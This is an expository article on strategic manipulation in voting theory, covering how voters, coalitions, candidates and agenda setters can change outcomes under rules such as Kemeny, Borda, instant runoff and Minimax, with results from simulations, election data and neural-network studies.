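Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair cannot gain by misreporting, because every other ranking lies between that result and her own. But a voter who agrees with the result on one pair can sometimes gain a lot. Lederer gives an example with five options in which such a voter raises her agreement from one pair to five by swapping only the last two options on her ballot.

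The other distance-based rules in the table apply a penalty to each ballot's Kemeny distance and pick the ranking with the smallest total penalty. Each further step of distance adds at least as much penalty as the one before, and at least one step adds more. Squaring the distance is one example. Suppose two rankings of five options, X and Y, agree on only one pair and tie for the smallest total, and the tie-break picks X. A voter whose true ranking is Y adds 9² = 81 to the total for X and nothing to the total for Y. If she reports the reverse of X, she adds 10² = 100 to X and 1² = 1 to Y. The difference grows from 81 to 99, so Y wins, and the number of pairs on which the outcome matches her true ranking rises from 1 to 10. Under the ordinary Kemeny rule the difference is 9 either way, so this lie doesn't help her.

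### The Minimal Compromise rule

The Minimal Compromise rule orders the options by the worst place that any voter gives them. Suppose one voter ranks five options ABCDE and another ranks them BCADE. B's worst place is second, A's and C's are third, D's is fourth and E's is fifth. If ties are broken alphabetically, the group ranking is BACDE. The first voter can still gain by reporting ADBCE. B then ties with A at third and C ties with D at fourth, so the group ranking becomes ABCDE, her true ranking.

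Lederer proved that the rule's ratio of *m* − 2 is the lowest possible for any rule that satisfies unanimity and scores each option only by how many voters put it in each place. This class includes all the positional rules that satisfy unanimity, but not the Kemeny rule. The ratio is lower when there are few voters and many options, as on many committees.

In a large electorate, however, the rule's ratio is low largely because votes have little effect on the ranking. On the 23-voter profile, at least four voters put each option last, so all three options tie and the tie-break determines the entire ranking. If one voter ranks a candidate last and everyone else ranks her first, she still ties with a candidate whom everyone else ranks last. The rule is a serious option only for small groups that want to give each member something close to a veto.

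### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

A ratio exaggerates gains that start from a low base. Plurality's ratio is infinite because a voter can go from 0 pairs to 1, but according to Lederer, a lie under plurality can gain a voter at most *m* − 2 pairs. With five options that is 3, while the Kemeny rule allows a gain of at least 4, so plurality's worst case is milder when gains are counted in pairs.

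The ratio also doesn't measure how often a lie works or the risk of guessing wrong. The profiles that produce the large values contain ties, or contests so close that one ballot decides them, and a voter who knew only the rule could not tell whether she was facing such a profile. In Lederer's four-option example, the fourth voter's lie brings the group ranking one pair closer to her own if the tie-break favours CDAB and moves it one pair further away if it doesn't, so she needs to know the tie-break to be sure of gaining.

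## How often can each rule be manipulated, and how hard is it?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem proves that under nearly every choice rule, some voter can gain by lying on some profile, but such profiles might be common or extremely rare. How common they are depends largely on whether a voter acts alone or with others. A voter who could gain must also find a false ballot that works, which may require a lot of computation or more information about the other voters than she has.

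### One voter in a large electorate

One ballot can change a plurality winner only if the top two options are tied or one vote apart. Such results become rarer as the electorate grows. If 100 people toss coins to choose between two options, the chance of an exact tie is about 8 per cent. With 10,000 people it is 0.8 per cent. The typical gap between the two totals grows with the square root of the number of voters, so with 100 times as many voters the typical gap is ten times as large and the chance of any particular small gap falls to a tenth.

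Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proves that the same pattern holds for instant runoff, every positional rule with whole-number points, and several Condorcet rules, including maximin. Suppose that all rankings are equally likely and that voters are independent, an assumption known as impartial culture. In a large electorate of *n* voters, the chance that some coalition of at most *B* voters can gain by misreporting is then of the order of

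min(*B*/√*n*, 1).

This means the chance stays between two fixed multiples of min(*B*/√*n*, 1), where *B* is the number of manipulators and *n* the number of voters. The multiples depend on the rule and the number of options, *m*. Among 10,000 voters, min(*B*/√*n*, 1) is 0.01 for one manipulator, 0.1 for ten and 1 for a hundred. Electing the option with the lowest score is much harder, because a coalition must close that option's gaps with all *m* − 1 others at once. For positional rules other than anti-plurality, the chance is of the order of min(*B*/√*n*, 1) to the power of *m* − 1. With three options, ten manipulators among 10,000 voters would have a chance of the order of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

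Impartial culture makes close results much more likely than they are in most real elections. If each of the 10,000 coin-tossers had a 52 per cent chance of choosing the first option, the chance of a tie would fall from 0.8 per cent to less than three in a million. Under Xia's general theorem, when voters' leanings clearly favour one option, as in this example, a small coalition's chance of success shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

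### Can a rule make manipulable profiles negligibly rare?

These results concern familiar rules. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan investigated whether a cleverly designed rule could confine manipulation to a tiny share of profiles. A dictatorship changed on a single profile does this trivially, so they asked about rules that are far from every strategyproof rule. A rule's distance ε from strategyproofness is the smallest share of profiles where the winner must change to make the rule strategyproof.

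Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, settled the question for any number of voters and at least three options. If a rule's distance from the strategyproof rules is at least ε, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *m*¹⁶⁶).

The share can therefore shrink as voters and options are added, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their numbers, so it cannot shrink exponentially. The formula is useless as a practical guarantee, since for ten voters and three options the share it guarantees is less than one profile in 10¹⁸⁵. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best constants, and Xia's result shows that the true share is much larger for common rules.

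Earlier versions of the theorem gave better bounds but applied to fewer rules. For neutral rules with four or more options, Isaksson and colleagues proved a bound of ε²/(10⁴ *n*³ *m*³⁰), where ε is the distance from the nearest rule that depends on only one voter. Neutrality excludes many ordinary elections, because an anonymous rule, which treats all voters alike, often needs a tie-break that favours some option. A rule that names a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral only if the number of options cannot be written as a sum of divisors, other than 1, of the number of voters. No such rule exists for ten voters and four options, because 4 = 2 + 2 and 2 divides 10.

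### Coalitions and the strength of the leading option

Most studies of coalitions set no limit on their size, because a party or campaign in a large election can ask thousands of supporters to misreport together. A profile is manipulable in these studies if some set of voters could elect an option they all prefer to the honest winner by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same. Under impartial culture, this measure barely distinguishes between the rules, because for many of them the share of manipulable profiles approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows.

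The rules start to differ in how often they can be manipulated once one option has a general advantage. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, used the Perturbed Culture model, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter adopts the same reference ranking, say A, B, C, D, with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The parameter θ measures how concentrated preferences are, from impartial culture at θ = 0 to full agreement at θ = 1.

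Under plurality, A expects a share θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of the first places. The voters who prefer B to A make up a share (1 − θ)/2, since only those with random rankings can do so. If they all vote for B, they win when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*, that is, when θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2).

With four options the threshold is 0.2. At θ = 0.1, A has 32.5 per cent of the first places and B's potential coalition has 45 per cent of the voters, so the coalition succeeds. At θ = 0.3, A has 47.5 per cent and the coalition has only 35 per cent, so it fails. In a large electorate the actual shares are almost certain to be close to the expected ones. As the electorate grows, the chance that a profile is manipulable therefore approaches 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, and Durand shows that the convergence is exponentially fast.

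In a two-round runoff, the two options with the most first places go to a final round. B's supporters can't beat A in the final, so they must keep A out of it by splitting their votes to lift both B and another option, such as C, above A. B needs at least θ + (1 − θ)/*m* from them, and C needs (1 − θ)/(2*m*) less than that, because some voters outside the coalition already rank C first. Adding the two requirements gives a threshold of (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3), which is 0 for three options and 1/17, or about 0.06, for four.

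Instant runoff has a threshold of 0 for any number of options. To defeat A, B's supporters must get A eliminated while B is still in the race. When *k* options remain, the one eliminated has at most the average share of first places, 1/*k*. A's share is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*, which is above the average whenever θ is positive. B's supporters can't reduce it, because they all prefer B to A and so were not giving A their first places anyway. A small advantage is reliable only in a large electorate. With four options and θ = 0.01, A's expected share of first places is 25.75 per cent, against an average of 25, and among 1,000 voters chance alone would often erase that lead.

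Durand calls an option a Super Condorcet Winner if it has more than the average share of first places in every set of remaining options that includes it. Such an option wins under instant runoff, and no coalition can stop it from winning. The Alaskan election of August 2022 had no Super Condorcet Winner. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but he had only 28.5 per cent of first choices among three candidates, below the average of one third, and a coalition of Palin's voters could have elected him.

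### Families of rules with the same threshold

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extended the calculation to nearly all standard ranking rules. With a lower threshold, a weaker leading option is enough to protect the result.

| Rules | How they choose | Threshold | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
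| Two-round runoff | Hold a final between the top two | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Maximin, Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Young | Mostly resolve cycles by the size of the majorities | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kemeny, Dodgson | Minimize disagreements or swaps | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Baldwin, Nanson | Remove options with low Borda scores | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
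| Plurality | Count first places | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Black | Elect the Condorcet winner, or else the Borda winner | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slater, Copeland | Count pairwise wins and ignore margins | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | Remove the option with the most last places | (*m* − 1)/(3*m* − 1) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin | Elect the option with the best median place | (*m* − 2)/(2*m* − 2) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
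| Borda rule | Add points for every place | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | Remove options with more last places than average | (*m* − 2)/*m* | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Anti-plurality | Count last places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With four options, Copeland's threshold can differ from the one shown, depending on how the rule treats ties.

The figure of 1/7 comes from burying. Suppose B's supporters want to defeat A under maximin, which elects the option with the best worst result. They can't raise B's vote against A, so they lower A's worst result by ranking a third option, C, above A on all their ballots. A's vote against C then comes only from voters who prefer A to both B and C, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. B's vote against A is (1 − θ)/2. The coalition fails if A's share against C is larger than B's share against A, which happens when θ is above 1/7.

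A similar calculation shows that the threshold of every Condorcet rule is at most 1/4 in this model. If, for every pair of other options, more than half of the voters prefer A to both, then A remains the Condorcet winner whatever a coalition does. This condition holds when θ is above 1/4. The Black rule's threshold is 1/4, while the Kemeny rule's is 1/7 with three options and approaches 1/4 as options are added.

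The Borda rule's threshold is high because a reference ballot puts A only one place above B, while a false ballot can put B *m* − 1 places above A. As described earlier, this rule limits what a single false ballot can achieve, but that limit offers little protection when a large part of the electorate lies at once.

### Tests on film ratings and American elections

Durand tested the predictions on two collections of preferences. The first consists of 2,243 profiles built from Netflix users' film ratings. The second contains 162 American elections collected by FairVote, which promotes ranked ballots. Durand filled in incomplete rankings and broke ties at random, making several versions of each profile.

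| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles, including the random versions | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Where no coalition can manipulate instant runoff | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Super Condorcet Winners thus account for almost all of instant runoff's resistance to manipulation. The FairVote percentages are based on fewer independent cases than there are profiles, and the remaining 3.7 per cent is equivalent to about six of the 162 elections.

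The other rules' rates differ greatly between the collections, and most are considerably lower on the FairVote ballots. But the order of these rules from least to most manipulable is similar in both collections and close to the order of the thresholds. Among profiles with at least five options, the rates within the maximin family differ by less than half a percentage point, and so do those within the Kemeny family, apart from some profiles that the software could not classify under Dodgson's rule. The model also predicts that two-round runoff becomes more manipulable than maximin once there are more than nine options, but on the Netflix data this happens between seven and eight.

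The model's predictions are less accurate for rules that depend on low or middle places. Coombs is more manipulable than its threshold suggests. Bucklin is more manipulable than predicted with three options and less manipulable than predicted with many. Anti-plurality and Kim–Roush are manipulable at almost the same rate, despite their different thresholds. This is probably because the reference ranking always puts the same option last and the same option second, so it doesn't give A fewer last places than most of its rivals.

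In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) used a different method and also found that instant runoff resists manipulation. They compared 54 rules in simulated three-candidate elections, drawing preferences from six sources, including two sets of survey data. Apart from dictatorial rules, the most resistant were instant runoff and a variant that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff.

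They also prove that adding this Condorcet step to a rule almost never gives coalitions a new opportunity. For instant runoff, the proof has three cases. If the ordinary rule does not elect an existing Condorcet winner, a majority prefers her to the person elected and could elect her by ranking her first, so a coalition could already manipulate the election. If the rule elects the Condorcet winner, no false ballots can make a rival beat her head-to-head, so the extra step can't help that rival. If there is no Condorcet winner, a coalition can create one only if a majority already prefers its candidate to the winner under honest voting, and that majority could have elected its candidate under the ordinary rule too.

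*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which covers 22 voting systems, finds that instant runoff and its variants are generally the most resistant to manipulation but seem to lose this advantage when preferences are single-peaked. The centre squeeze is a plausible reason. When instant runoff eliminates a moderate Condorcet winner, a majority prefers her to the candidate who wins and could elect her by ranking her first.

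All these rates measure how often manipulation is possible, but give little indication of how easy it is. A profile counts as manipulable whether the coalition needs three voters or 40 per cent of the electorate. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could account for the coalition's size, the risk that its plan backfires, and other voters' ability to block it. A high rate matters even if nobody organizes a coalition, because it means that in many elections a group of honest voters could have had a better result by lying about their preferences.

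### How hard is it to find the false ballot?

A voter who knows everyone else's ballot can in principle try all *m*! ballots she could cast. With five options there are 120, but with twenty there are more than two quintillion. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that this difficulty might protect elections, because a voter may as well be honest if finding a successful lie takes too long.

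They showed that for plurality, the Borda rule and several others, a simple procedure finds a successful false ballot for a single voter whenever such a ballot exists. Under the Borda rule, the voter ranks the option she wants to elect first, then ranks the rest by the points they receive from the other voters, from fewest to most. For a voter in the 23-voter example whose true ranking is C, B, A, this procedure produces the burying ballot described earlier, C, A, B, because the other voters give A fewer points than B.

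But for a variant of Copeland's rule, they proved that the problem is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as a large class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a manipulation for one voter under instant runoff is also NP-hard, because each change to the ballot can alter the whole order of elimination. In 2011 two teams proved the same for the Borda rule with two manipulators. A single manipulator can easily work out how to vote, but two must divide the points between their ballots so that no rival receives too many in total.

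NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so finding a manipulation can be NP-hard even if an algorithm does it quickly on all but a few contrived profiles. It also concerns elections in which the number of options can grow without limit. When the number of options is small and fixed, a single voter can quickly try every ballot.

Experiments suggest that hard cases are unusual. Before the proof for the Borda rule, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, adapted two simple methods for packing items into bins and dividing jobs among processors. In many elections, these methods quickly found a manipulation that used the fewest possible voters. For instant runoff, the experiments in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) suggest that one voter needs only a limited search to find a successful lie or prove that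 none exists. The same paper describes an earlier experiment on anti-plurality in which voters had different weights. Manipulation was hard to compute in one special situation, but adding a single voter whose preferences were unrelated to the others' made it easy again.

Durand's software provides further evidence. It checked thousands of profiles for whether any coalition could manipulate the result. With up to eleven options, it determined the answer in nearly every case, even for the Kemeny rule, where just computing the winner from honest votes is NP-hard. Dodgson's rule had the largest share of undecided profiles, about 5 per cent.

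Mossel and Rácz also prove that a random lie can work. If a random voter in a random profile shuffles a random group of four neighbouring options on her ballot, her chance of gaining is again at least inverse polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". But the chance they guarantee is even smaller than the bound given above, so the theorem doesn't show that random lies are a practical method, and the experiments are better evidence of that.

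### Manipulation with limited information

The frequency studies and the hardness results assume that manipulators know every other ballot. Real voters usually know much less, perhaps only the results of a poll. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) studied how much a single voter can gain by manipulating with such limited information. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to choose a ballot in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

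Each network received the values that its voter placed on the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the whole electorate:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each pairwise contest
- the margin of each pairwise contest
- the order of those margins by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly

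The network then chose among all possible rankings, including the honest one. Holliday and colleagues measured profit as how much more the voter valued the winner, on average, than the winner under honest voting, as a share of the difference in value between her best and worst candidates. They compared this with the profit of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot. They also tried networks of 26 sizes, assuming that a harder task needs a larger network.

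The eight rules were plurality, the Borda rule, instant runoff, Black, Nanson, Split Cycle, Stable Voting (which chooses among Split Cycle's winners), and Minimax (another name for maximin). The Borda rule was highly manipulable even with limited information, and small networks could learn to manipulate it. Plurality was also easy to manipulate, and Black shared some of Borda's weakness because it uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. Instant runoff was also quite resistant to the networks, although an ideal manipulator could gain more under it than under some of the other rules.

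The most useful information was which candidate wins each pairwise contest. When each voter's values for the candidates were random, large enough networks could profit from this information alone under all eight rules, though the profit was small under some. Exact margins were much more useful than the winners alone only under Borda and Black. First-place totals, which resemble an ordinary opinion poll, were of little use with six candidates except under plurality.

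With information about the honest winner, networks achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but under Minimax and Split Cycle they gained almost nothing or did worse than honest voters. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearer candidates, even the best networks could not profit under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson, whichever information they were given.

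NP-hardness again gave little protection against manipulation. Manipulating Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but networks learned to profit from manipulating it in two of the three models of preferences. Manipulation did get harder with more candidates, and the networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal profit as the number rose from three to six.

### Why the studies favour different rules

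Instant runoff resists manipulation better in the coalition studies, while Minimax and Split Cycle resist it better in the neural-network study. The results differ mainly because the studies consider different numbers of manipulators. In a committee of eleven, several candidates may have only one or two first-place votes, so one ballot can often change which of them instant runoff eliminates, and that can change the winner. Under Minimax, one ballot changes each pairwise margin by at most two votes. A voter who wants to defeat a Condorcet winner must make that candidate appear to lose to a third candidate, and a single ballot can do this only if the contest between those two was already close.

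Large coalitions, by contrast, can manipulate Minimax more easily than instant runoff. Thousands of voters who bury a Condorcet winner can turn one of her comfortable pairwise victories into a heavy defeat, and Minimax may then elect their candidate. Under instant runoff, even a very large coalition cannot take first-place votes from a Super Condorcet Winner, because none of its members ranked her first to begin with.

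The assumptions about preferences also differ. One of the neural-network study's models makes all rankings equally likely, which corresponds to θ = 0 in Durand's model. Instant runoff's protection against manipulation depends on there being a leading candidate, which happens only by chance at θ = 0. The results are therefore compatible. Minimax and Split Cycle did better against a lone voter in a small committee, and instant runoff did better against organized groups in a large election.

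### How often do real voters misreport?

Even when voters could gain by lying, they may not do so. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe (2013) used data from a Japanese general election to estimate separately how many voters were willing to vote strategically and how many actually misreported their preferences. They estimated that 63 to 85 per cent of voters were strategic, meaning they considered which candidates could win, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose a candidate other than their favourite. Most of the others had no reason to, because their favourite was one of the two leading candidates.

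A count of false ballots can therefore greatly underestimate how many voters would lie if they had a reason to. It can also miss the effect of strategic voting on who stands for election. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that when voters habitually compromise under plurality, a third party finds it extremely difficult to challenge two established ones. If third parties stop putting up candidates, fewer voters have a favourite to abandon, and the count of false ballots falls.

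## How can the list of options or the order of votes change the result?

The winner can change when a party decides not to stand, when someone adds an option to the ballot, or when someone decides which options a committee votes on first. This can happen even if every voter reports her true ranking and no voter's opinion changes.

### Clones

Options are clones if every voter ranks them together, with no other option in between. They might be two candidates from the same party or two drafts of one resolution.

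Under plurality, a clone takes votes from the option it resembles. Suppose five voters prefer Y to X and four prefer X to Y, so Y wins. If Y′, a clone of Y, enters and two of the five put it first, X wins with four first places, against three for Y and two for Y′.

Under the Borda rule, a clone can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a Borda spoiler, A beats C by 3 votes to 2 until B enters just below C on every ballot, and C then wins by 7 points to 6. B, a clone of C, sits between C and A on the ballots of C's supporters, which raises C's lead over A on each of those ballots from one point to two, while A's lead on each of the other ballots is still one point.

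In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923 (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025, *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*). Together, the two Republicans had 61 per cent of the three candidates' votes. Nicolaus Tideman, who began the formal study of clones in 1987, recalls winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend.

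Tideman proposed that a rule should be independent of clones. Removing one of a set of clones from the ballot must not change whether the winner comes from that set, or whether any particular option outside it wins. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), instant runoff was the only well-known rule he examined that passed, because the ballots of an eliminated clone go to another clone. Tideman then designed Ranked Pairs, which also elects Condorcet winners. This rule goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. A later refinement of Ranked Pairs is fully independent of clones, and so are Split Cycle and the Schulze rule, which compares options by chains of majorities.

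The Kemeny rule fails this test. In the thirteen-voter cycle described earlier, it elects Peter by overriding James's win over him, which has a margin of 1. If three clones of James join the ballot, electing Peter would require overriding four such wins, with a total margin of 4. The rule instead overrides Peter's win over Paul, which has a margin of 3, so Paul wins.

Independence of clones doesn't settle which clone should win. Berker and colleagues give an example with twelve voters:

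| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A₁ | A₂ | B | C |
| 2 | A₂ | A₁ | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A₂ | A₁ |
| 3 | C | A₂ | A₁ | B |

Plurality elects B, but would elect A₁ if A₂ withdrew. Instant runoff elects A₁ whether or not A₂ runs, although nine of the twelve voters prefer A₂ to A₁. A stricter condition, composition consistency, requires a rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best option within it. Berker and colleagues found a variant of Ranked Pairs that meets this condition. They suggest that American parties may still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections partly because instant runoff meets only the weaker condition.

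### Options that are almost clones

In a large election, a few voters will nearly always rank another candidate between two similar ones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, investigated whether the guarantee still holds when only a small share of voters do this. No rule that follows the majority when there are two options can meet the guarantee in the strict sense. Suppose 50 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. B and C are clones, and only the last voter ranks C between A and B.

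- If A wins, B should win when A withdraws, but C beats B by 51 to 50.
- If B wins, C should win when B withdraws, but A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C wins, B should win when C withdraws, but A beats B by 51 to 50.

The same argument works for any odd number of voters, so the share who separate the pair can be arbitrarily small.

Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs, which are independent of perfect clones, also handle near-clones better in real elections than plurality and the Borda rule do. Delemazure found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish council elections, but found more than 650 pairs of candidates where at most a fifth of the voters ranked anyone between the two. In nearly every pair, both candidates came from the same party. Under instant runoff and Ranked Pairs, removing one of the two left the result unchanged for 94 per cent of the pairs, if a win passing from one near-clone to the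 other counts as no change. The figure was 84 per cent for plurality and the Borda rule.

Delemazure also checked whether removing one losing candidate could change the winner. This was possible in 32 per cent of the elections under plurality, 16 per cent under the Borda rule, 7 per cent under instant runoff and 2 per cent under Ranked Pairs. These figures use only ballots that rank every candidate, which left just 43 voters in one election, so the results on all the ballots may differ.

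### Candidates who enter or withdraw

A candidate can change the result without resembling another candidate. In the 23-voter example, C cannot win under plurality, but if C withdraws, B wins instead of A. Under instant runoff in Alaska in 2022, Palin could have made Begich win by not running.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that almost every rule gives some losing candidate this kind of influence. Their theorem has four conditions:

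- There are at least three potential candidates.
- Voters may have any strict rankings of them.
- The rule names one winner for every possible set of entrants, using only the voters' rankings of those entrants.
- If every voter ranks the same entrant above the others, that entrant wins.

Unless one voter always gets her favourite, there is then some profile of voters' rankings for which a losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing from the full field. The proof first considers profiles in which everyone ranks the same three candidates at the top. For these profiles, the rule's choices must follow a group ranking, so Arrow's theorem implies that one voter dictates the result. Further steps show that she also dictates the result for the other profiles.

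Suppose a losing candidate is not a voter, and her withdrawal would change the winner from X to Y. The rule ignores her preferences, so her decision has the same effect whichever of the two she prefers. She therefore gains by withdrawing if she prefers Y and by running if she prefers X, even though she cannot win. This argument fails when candidates also vote, because a change in her preferences may then change the result. In a 1998 draft of the paper, Dutta and colleagues describe a procedure without a dictator for three voting candidates and one other voter, under which no candidate ever gains by withdrawing when all three are running.

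Candidates' decisions about whether to run may never settle down. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) describes a voting rule for four candidates where this can happen. Under some preferences, no matter who runs, at least one candidate would do better by reversing her decision.

The theorem shows that such profiles exist, but not that they are common. A Condorcet winner remains one when any other candidate withdraws, so under rules that elect Condorcet winners, a loser has this influence only when there is a cycle or a tie. Berker and colleagues add that running is always a best choice under a rule that is independent of clones if candidates' preferences over one another follow the clone sets, so that each favours her own clones.

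### The order of votes

Committees often vote on two options at a time, drop the loser and put the winner against the next option. This is the amendment procedure. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the three-voter cycle. The order of the votes then determines the winner:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
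| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

If voters are sincere, the option that enters last always wins, because it meets the one option it can beat. In the first row, voters who look ahead know that A would lose to C in the second vote and that B would beat C, so they treat the first vote as a choice between C and B. The majority that prefers B to C therefore votes for B, including the voter whose favourite is A. Whoever sets the order can still obtain any of the three results, but must know whether voters will be sincere or look ahead.

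A Condorcet winner wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order of votes, but the order can matter under the successive procedure, in which a group votes on whether to accept the first option, then the second, and so on. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) points out that with sincere voters, a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it is one of the last two options in the order. In the 23-voter example, suppose voters accept an option only if it is their favourite among those left. B wins if it comes second or third, but if it comes first, only 8 voters accept it, and C then beats A by 14 to 9.

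### Policies that differ in several respects

With three options in a cycle, the person who sets the agenda can make any of them win. When policies vary in two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and on roads, she may be able to reach any policy. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal point, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy is unbeaten, which is very unlikely. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

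A series of majority votes can lead to a policy that every voter likes less than the original. Suppose the ideal points of three voters form an equilateral triangle, and the current policy is at its centre, 2 units from each of them. Reflecting the current policy across the line through two of the ideal points gives a point exactly as far from both as the current policy. A proposal just short of that point is slightly better for both voters and passes by 2 to 1. If the agenda setter repeats this with each side of the triangle in turn, the policy moves to about 2, 3.5, 5.3 and then 6.9 units from the centre. After four votes, it is more than 5 units from every voter's ideal point, so all three would rather have kept the original policy.

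### What restrains the agenda setter

McKelvey's result assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters approve any improvement, however small. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that the setter's power is limited even then. The paper uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the yolk's radius is *r*, a single vote can move the policy at most 2*r* further from the yolk's centre, and *k* votes can move it at most 2*kr* further. The setter can move the policy inwards much more easily, reaching any point closer to the centre in at most two votes.

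In the triangle, the yolk has a radius of 1, half the distance from the centre to each ideal point. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be much smaller, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are many voters. When the yolk is that small, reaching an extreme result takes a long series of votes that swing from one side to the other.

Ordinary procedural rules restrict the setter further. If each proposal can change the policy only a little, the outward steps get shorter as the policy moves away from the centre. With a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6 units per proposal, a vote can move the policy outwards by 2 units when it is 2 units from the centre, but by only about 0.6 when it is 10 units away. British and American parliamentary practice also normally puts the status quo to the vote last, so a new policy must beat it directly to be adopted.

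Foresight also protects voters if the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, concluded that how a group builds its agenda limits what strategic voters will choose. They later proved that the setter cannot obtain a policy that the status quo covers. The status quo covers a policy if it beats that policy and every option that beats the status quo also beats that policy.

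But foresight may not help if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. From best to worst, the voters rank the policies Z, W, X, Y; X, Y, Z, W; and Y, Z, W, X. The setter, who does not vote, ranks them W, X, Y, Z. The current policy is Z, which all three voters prefer to W.

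If the agenda is fixed and voters look ahead, the best result she can get is X. If she can instead choose proposals freely over three rounds, she gets W by proposing Y, then X, then W. In each later round, she will propose the policy she likes best among those that can pass. Voters therefore know in the first round that accepting Y will lead to W and rejecting it will lead to X. Two of the three voters prefer W to X, so they accept Y.

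Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter always gets her favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary in three or more dimensions, but usually fails with one or two. A setter can therefore gain by bundling separate issues. She also needs a deadline, because in other models her power is much weaker if the group can reopen the question indefinitely.

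### Experiments with agendas

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Charles Plott and Michael Levine (1978) describe testing their theory of agenda control on their own flying club, which had to choose how many aircraft to keep and of what types. Discussion had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, on which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting, and Plott and Levine had both their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They also ran several series of laboratory experiments in which committees eliminated options in stages. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

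The agenda may have a major influence only in a narrow range of settings. A follow-up study, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), accepts that the agenda can be a major influence but treats this as clearly established only where committee members can hardly talk to one another. The flying club is weak evidence for groups that can talk more freely, because it met only once and nobody can know what it would have chosen under another agenda.

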